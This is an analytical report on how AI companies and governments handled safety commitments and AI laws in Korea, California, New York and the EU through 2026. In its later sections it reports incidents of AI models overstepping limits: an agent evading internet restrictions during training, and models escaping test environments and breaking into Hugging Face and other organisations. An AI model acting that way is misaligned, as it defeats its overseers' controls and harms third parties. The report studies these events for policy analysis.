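Companies can therefore avoid both the binding duties of Article 34 and the effort duty of Article 35 by adding a reviewer. If the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the system, applicants may be better off than with an assessment. If not, the company has done much the same as the Japanese employers who renamed their career tracks. The company itself first judges which of these it has done. It can ask the ministry to confirm its status, but the ministry's answer is guidance and does not bind a court.

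The ministry said in January that few uses of AI other than highly automated cars would currently count as high-impact, and that the rules were meant for future risks. The decree then exempted self-driving cars, along with digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships, from some or all of the Article 34 measures if they comply with their own sectors' laws. If the ministry is right, Article 35 applies to hardly anyone yet, so a low number of assessments would be very weak evidence that companies ignore effort duties.

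The decree also made the transparency rules easier to meet. A company can give advance notice in its terms of service, in a manual or on packaging. It can label most AI output with either a visible mark or data that only a machine can read. If it uses machine-only data, it must also tell people at least once in words or sound. Deepfakes always need a label that people can perceive.

#### The grace period

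The government promised to hold off on fines for at least a year and, during that time, to investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee Geun-woo stresses that the government has deferred the sanctions but not the duties, and Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

For now, a company that leaves out a label is in nearly the same position as one that skips an impact assessment. Any difference in compliance during 2026 would come mainly from the wording of the duties and from what companies expect to happen in 2027. That difference would still be informative, since Araki argues that employers prepare for binding rules they see coming, and Korea's rule on mixed boards had firm wording and high uptake despite carrying no penalty. But the effect of the fines will not be measurable before 2027.

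### The record up to December 2026

It is unclear how many companies have carried out an impact assessment, labelled their output or appointed a representative. Park's article and the two lawyers' guides, which date from August, give no figures.

The best numbers come from the ministry's support desk, which had received 461 online requests for advice by late September, according to the Electronic Times in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact. The remaining 132 covered all other subjects, presumably including impact assessments.

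Companies may be concentrating on the duties that can cost them money, but the numbers could also reflect how many companies each duty covers. Transparency applies to every company that offers a generative AI service, while impact assessments concern only a few. The companies that asked the 117 questions about high-impact status were taking the first step towards complying with Articles 34 and 35, although perhaps they hoped to hear that neither applied to them.

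Some frontier developers probably fall under Article 32. It covers systems that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have broad and serious effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Park wrote in 2026 that no Korean model had reached this level. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both are American models that newer ones have since replaced.

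The safety guideline is much more specific than anything under Article 35. A developer must send the ministry its safety documents within three months of determining that a system qualifies, and report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it. These rules partly overlap with the promises that frontier developers made in Seoul in 2024. It is unclear whether any developer has filed documents yet.

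The duty to appoint a representative should reach more foreign companies, because it does not depend on computing power. A company without an office in Korea needs one if it exceeds any of these thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year
- AI revenue of 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in Korea in the last three months of that year

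Park adds that an earlier fine under the Act also triggers the duty to appoint a representative. The representative submits safety results, handles requests to confirm high-impact status, and supports the measures under Article 34. Shin & Kim does not list impact assessments among these tasks.

There is also little evidence on how ready companies are for the Act. Park cites a December 2025 report by Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports startups, in which young companies complained that the Act was burdensome and admitted that they knew little about it and were poorly prepared for it.

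Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Others would ease the labelling rules, for instance by exempting simple edits such as color correction.

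None of the bills that Ahn describes would make impact assessments compulsory. One would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff, so more companies would have a duty to attempt them. The articles added to the Act since it became law mostly promote the industry by helping with the cost of using AI products and supporting research institutes.

### Criticism from both sides

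Civil society groups think the Act is too weak. APC (2025), an international digital rights network, published a Korean report that objects that the Act bans no uses of AI, defines high-impact AI too narrowly, sets penalties too low and provides poor remedies for people harmed by AI. Lee Sangeun (2025), reporting on the dispute over the draft decree for the newspaper Hankyung, quoted the charge that AI would be "effectively unregulated".

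Article 35 looks like a compromise with these critics. In 2023 Korea's National Human Rights Commission called for a human rights impact assessment and for the removal of a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later. Legislators removed the clause and included the assessment, but only as an effort duty. Park reports that ministry officials privately described the regulatory parts of the Act as a concession to win support from activists and progressive lawmakers. This bargaining resembles that behind Japan's equal employment law, although here the ministry wanted a law to promote AI and accepted some regulation to get it.

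Industry mainly complains about uncertainty and cost. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, raised "serious concerns" about the draft decree, including its requirements for impact assessments, even though no company can be fined for skipping one. Its members may expect customers to ask for assessments anyway, or they may expect the duty to become stricter. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (ITIF, 2025) criticises the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers".

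The support desk's figures back up the complaint about clarity. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" impact, and that legislators should define the term in binding rules rather than in ministry notices. Companies also said that invisible labels were hardly worth using because they had to add a visible or spoken notice anyway.

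The two sides agree on more than it seems, because unclear duties burden companies and also leave everyone else less protected. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that it was still unclear which company had which duty, and that people had no adequate way to get redress when an AI system acted by itself and caused an accident, as ZDNet Korea reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026).

The ministry has mainly answered industry by saying that the Act follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and is mostly devoted to promoting AI. It has also conceded a grace period and a support desk. But it resisted a longer delay, and in July 2025 it denied having decided to postpone the rules for three years, as one bill proposed. The ministry has less to offer civil society, because its argument that few systems count as high-impact, which reassures companies, confirms activists' fears.

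The ministry has also set up a task force to amend the Act. The presidential council on AI wants the amended text to protect affected persons instead of users and to divide duties more clearly between developers, resellers and the organisations that use AI. Park would move the impact assessment to the organisations that use AI, and might start with public bodies only. The assessment would then be done by organisations that deal directly with the people affected. But if the duty covered only public bodies, applicants to private employers would lose the one protection, though a weak one, that the present Act gives them.

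## Whether AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments

The leading AI companies had been making public safety promises for about two years before Japan's and Korea's AI statutes took effect. They mostly kept the parts that took little effort or were easy to show, such as publishing a safety framework. They did less where a promise was vague or demanding, and by mid-2026 four of them had weakened the most demanding one, a pledge to stop if they could not make a model safe.

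### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let a thief run a copy
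- reward outsiders for reporting flaws
- make AI-generated audio and images recognizable
- report what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- work on problems such as cancer and climate change

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could sign and have very few obligations until it caught up. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

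Sixteen companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, and the total reached 20. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

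The third set of commitments is the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules, such as requiring stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

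| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was a little over half. The published paper gives both 54% and 53.3%, but the scores it lists average 52.5%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged under 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's business.

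Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies got zero. Only Anthropic described a program against insider threats. Half the companies also got zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All 16 did report what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

#### Why silence counted as failure

A company got a zero whenever the search found too little evidence, so a zero could mean that the company broke the promise or that it kept the promise without writing about it. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and claimed to support transparency. They add that a company could raise its score by publishing more.

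That is a fair way to measure accountability, but it can understate what companies did. The problem is worst for model weight security, because publishing a full description of a company's defenses could help a thief. In addition, some of the eleven companies that scored zero hardly develop models.

However, the effect on the overall result is limited. If all 16 companies were actually protecting their weights perfectly, they would together gain 40 points out of 480, and the average would rise from about 52% to 61%.

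Other scoring rules favored the companies. Those that made no audio or image models still got full marks for making such content recognizable as AI-generated, and leaving out those points would lower the average to about 49%. The researchers also relied on what companies said about themselves and gave credit for a good step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. For instance, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

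The study is therefore good evidence that companies had not shown they were keeping their promises, but weaker evidence that they were breaking them. It has no scores from before July 2023, so it does not measure whether companies changed their behavior.

#### Vague promises and weak compliance

The scores also don't capture how well companies met their commitments. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded important ones such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. This was arguably enough to comply because the commitment was so loosely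 worded.

The companies set up the program they had promised but excluded from it some of the problems it was supposed to find. Their compliance was formal, much like that of the Japanese employers who opened the managerial track to women on paper.

The commitment to test for self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, was more specific and so easier to check. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta did so. Meta confirmed that it did not test for this specifically, but said it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a first step towards self-replication.

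### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was much easier to check, because it had a deadline and the document either existed or did not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the contents of every framework METR could find in December 2025. The count below combines its lists.

| Seoul signatories | Companies |
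|---|---|
| Signed | 20 |
| Had published a framework | 12 |
| Set capability thresholds in it | 9 |
| Also set conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six companies in the last row were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Fewer than a third of signatories had a framework with all the main parts they had promised. Cohere's framework had neither thresholds nor halting conditions.

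METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, of the eight that had not published one, IBM had described its existing AI governance and Samsung had a framework for AI on its devices. The other six were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

Some of the companies that did publish were late. In February 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to keep at least part of the promise. The group named Mistral, Meta and xAI in a press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's March review still listed xAI's framework as a draft (METR, 2025).

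#### Whether anyone could check the frameworks

Outsiders can use a published framework to hold a company to account only if they can tell when the company breaks it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

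Those standards are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure only what companies wrote, not what they did. A more useful benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, so every company could have promised considerably more without inventing new practices.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. The researchers concluded that vague wording made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. Japanese judges had much the same difficulty with effort duties, although in this case the companies chose the wording.

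*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* found in May 2025 that it was often unclear whether companies followed their frameworks. An independent reviewer with access to internal records could check more than the public can. The paper noted that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company got more than a C+ overall. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce extreme risks from AI, also counts whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the overall grades partly measure support for a prohibition that neither the White House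 nor the Seoul commitments mention.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

The promise to stop was the most important one and the hardest to keep. Anthropic had already made a version of it before the Seoul summit, in its first policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that policy, whose safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models improved faster than its safety procedures.

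The pledge weakened in two steps, which Williams and Freund describe in detail in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, a footnote widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

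Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. But it turned several stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights.

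#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) mainly argued that the harder safeguards needed collective action, because if it stopped alone, it would fall behind while less careful companies continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that the strongest security standard was not yet achievable.

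Another reason was that Anthropic had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold in its if-then rules. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic said it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in these unclear cases.

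Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This was a flaw in the design, since the company that would bear the cost of a pause also judged whether one was due.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It describes the goals as nonbinding but will publicly grade its own progress. This arrangement resembles a self-imposed best-efforts duty, with publicity as the only sanction.

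#### What critics made of it

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some people now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they faulted Anthropic for letting people believe that its pledge to pause was firmer than it was. They also thought that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the obstacle to pausing was a collective action problem, and that its new reports would leave it largely "grading its own homework".

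The defense is convincing about the value of honesty but less convincing about the timing. Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it dropped the pledge before learning what it would have to sacrifice to keep it. The argument about competitors was also not new in 2026, and a company that believes nobody can pause alone should not have let the public think it would.

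Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Its version history lists three more versions between April and the end of May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a later version 3.4. Regular revision is sensible when technology changes this fast, but anyone checking compliance first has to establish which commitments applied at the time.

#### Other companies' pledges

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. These four companies were among the six signatories whose frameworks had contained conditions for halting both development and deployment.

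If companies make their safeguards depend on what competitors do, one developer can release all the others from their promises. Suppose four companies each promise strict safeguards unless a rival releases a similar model without them. If a fifth company releases such a model, all four may relax their safeguards without breaking their promises.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, two of the companies that had weakened their pledges stopped or delayed some of their work. OpenAI was the first, pausing some of its training on 18 August after an autonomous cyberattack. It said it wanted to ensure the technology's safety (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)).

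In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, after an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). In October, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

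Both pauses followed an incident, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI's earlier promises had much effect. A company whose agent has just evaded its controls has good reason to stop and fix them, with or without a safety framework. The pauses do show that OpenAI could stop briefly, even while competing with other developers.

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident preceded it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably behaves as intended. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For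 Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to areas such as alignment, but kept selling its current products (Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The delay partly undercuts the argument Anthropic made in February, because the company slowed down without waiting for its competitors. But a self-imposed delay of a few weeks is a much lighter burden than a duty to wait until a model is safe, however long that takes. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

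The old pledge is difficult to credit for the delay, because Anthropic had dropped it nine months earlier. The pledge may have had a lasting influence on how the company thinks. Or Anthropic may have cared about these risks all along, in which case that concern would explain both the pledge and the delay.

Companies have been much more cautious about promising a longer stop. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

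### What access government testers got

Some companies also agreed to let government institutes test their models, which could reduce the public's dependence on what companies say about themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that several had agreed, at the time of the summit, to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the equivalent US institute direct access to their models for risk assessments.

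Wang and colleagues gave only those two of the 16 companies the point for sharing information with the government. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it. Joining a consortium was another promise companies could keep with little effort.

Direct access gives an institute more than Japan's AI Safety Institute gets by testing models already on sale. An early test can reveal a danger while the developer still has time to fix it. But a memorandum that lets an institute assess a model does not by itself give the institute power to block the model's release.

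Outside testing is also less useful if it finishes after a company has started using the model internally. Internal use can last weeks or months before the model is sold, and a model that evades its controls can do damage during that time. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, and some of that testing finished after many of its staff had started using the model. The institute's reviewers also worried about the independence of some outside testers, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid them. That concern applies less to a government testing institute than to a contractor that hopes for more work.

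### What companies would have done anyway

Nobody has compared similar companies with and without safety commitments, so the evidence on their effect comes from timing and companies' own accounts. The White House commitments appear to have had a small effect. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, asked signatories about their progress, Amazon (2025) answered that it continued to invest in safety "in line with" the commitments. Google replied that the commitments built on work it had started in 2014. Companies like to present themselves as responsible from the start, but the first signatories' higher scores also suggest that the commitments mostly described what those companies already did.

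The Seoul commitments look more effective, at least at producing documents. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, which inspired the commitments. The commitments therefore cannot explain why those three frameworks exist, though they may explain many of the others. METR's August 2024 analysis covered three frameworks, and its March 2025 update, a month after the deadline, covered twelve. In December 2025 there were still only twelve.

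The cluster around the deadline, followed by nine months without a new framework, suggests that the deadline mattered. If companies had instead been preparing for laws that now require such documents, more of them would probably have published later in 2025. But two of the nine new frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments after the summit and may have signed because they already planned to publish frameworks.

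The deadline apparently prompted only companies that were willing to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had produced one by late 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, had not produced one by mid-2026 either. The comparison covers only five companies, but it gives no sign that signing made a difference to Chinese companies.

The best evidence that a promise changed a company's conduct comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard for more dangerous models. It put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, and some other companies have since introduced similar filters. This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and the company might have built the filters anyway to avoid a scandal.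 Still, the promise specified a danger and the level of protection it required, and it applied to the launch of a product Anthropic wanted to sell. The pledge to pause was much less detailed about the higher danger levels, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching them.

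## What changed when safety commitments became law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models turned parts of developers' voluntary promises into binding duties. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a fine under any of them. The laws have changed what developers write down and what officials can find out, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how developers build and release models.

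### Where the three laws stand

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement" and publish a safety framework, according to the official digest carried by CalMatters. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version she signed in March 2026 as close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could have influenced developers in 2026 only if they were preparing for it.

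The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | Much the same | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the EU code write a framework for the AI Office |
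| Incident reports | To the state, normally within 15 days | To the state, within 72 hours | To the AI Office |
| Whistleblowers | Some employees can sue over retaliation | No private right to sue | Secure channel to the AI Office |
| Left to the company | How much risk to accept, and most tests and safeguards | Much the same, unless the state writes stricter rules | Whether to sign the code or comply in another way |
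| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) can be much larger than American ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine for one violation in California is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The EU could fine the same developer $600 million.

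Both states had planned stricter laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California also cut its maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. California lawmakers also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and chose not to make public the risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. Developers must still give the state confidential summaries of those assessments.

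The federal government has opposed such state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already opened an inquiry into overriding them, which 24 attorneys general opposed, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Neither move had displaced SB 53 by autumn 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law.

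### Rules that companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, the state enforces a framework whose content the company mostly chooses. The statute lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but does not specify how strict the company has to be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

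SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking the promises in their frameworks but not for making weak ones, so a cautious lawyer has reason to recommend promising less. For example, if a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release, a developer that skips a test breaks the law. If it first changes the promise to "we may consider outside testing", it can skip the test legally.

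This is almost the reverse of an effort duty, because California's legislators included a penalty but let each company set most of the goal.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, and nothing in the law prevented this. There is no evidence that legal liability was one of its reasons. But such a promise is riskier for a company when it appears in a document that an attorney general can enforce.

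The best argument for this design is that legislators know too little to write the rules themselves. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies choose and disclose their methods and the state checks them. The checking is the weak part of the design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The same late amendments had also reduced the number of potential whistleblowers.

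### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Midas Project made the first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had written before the law. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only under narrower conditions, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

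A developer that writes its own rule can also claim to know what the rule was supposed to mean. A court might reject that claim, but no court has had to decide yet.

On 28 May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet both SB 53 and the EU's rules. That was almost five months after the California law took effect and nine weeks before EU enforcement began, so the European deadline may have mattered more.

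OpenAI's new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four. OpenAI had earlier removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, and the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control either. The law very likely changed what OpenAI promised about these risks, since OpenAI wrote the new framework for regulators and used their categories.

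OpenAI seems to have changed its practice less. It promised to assign each new model a risk tier in each of the four categories. Forlini found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had continued to assess these models under the older framework. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026, while OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies.

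OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If it never assigned them, this is formal compliance, since OpenAI kept using its old document. The new framework at least made the gap visible. The Midas Project could check for a missing tier much more easily than it could settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The hacks of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the statute, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. In a late round of amendments, lawmakers had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and so lost much of the early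 warning they wanted.

Officials turned to older laws. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It is unclear whether the investigation covers possible breaches of SB 53. Unlike a request under Japan's AI Promotion Act, a subpoena compels a company to answer, but attorneys general had subpoena power long before SB 53.

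The hack also changed OpenAI's position on the law. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Embarrassment over the hack is enough to explain the timing, though OpenAI could have had both motives.

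How many incidents developers have reported to California is not public. The state is due to start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

### The EU's year without enforcement

The EU came close to testing a binding duty without a penalty from August 2025 to August 2026, when developers had legal duties but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could offer developers an easier way to comply with the EU AI Act. It explains how to meet the Act's requirements, and the European Commission promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. Most of the relevant developers signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

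Developers have less freedom under the code than under SB 53 because they did not write the code alone and cannot revise it alone. They still choose many of their own thresholds, but must defend them to the AI Office.

The record of that first year is mixed. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, calls the office's approach at the time "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Digital Watch reported in *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* that several leading companies were slow to publish the required summaries of their training data or kept them vague. The requirement was firmly worded, but the companies had commercial and legal reasons to hide this information.

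Developers were more forthcoming about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organizations during tests, told the Commission about the hacks before the public learned of them, according to EU officials quoted by Euronext. California's law did not require OpenAI to report its hack. The EU's rules may have contributed to this openness, but both companies were about to disclose the incidents anyway, and enforcement was only days away.

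#### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* adds that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

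The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, after finding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Unlike Japanese officials, the AI Office can fine a company that fails to answer or gives incomplete information, and it can demand access to the model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

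The EU may still be unable to punish anyone for the July hacks. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. California's reporting rule missed the OpenAI hack for a different reason. But both laws are less certain to apply before a model reaches customers, and some of the most serious accidents of 2026 happened at that stage.

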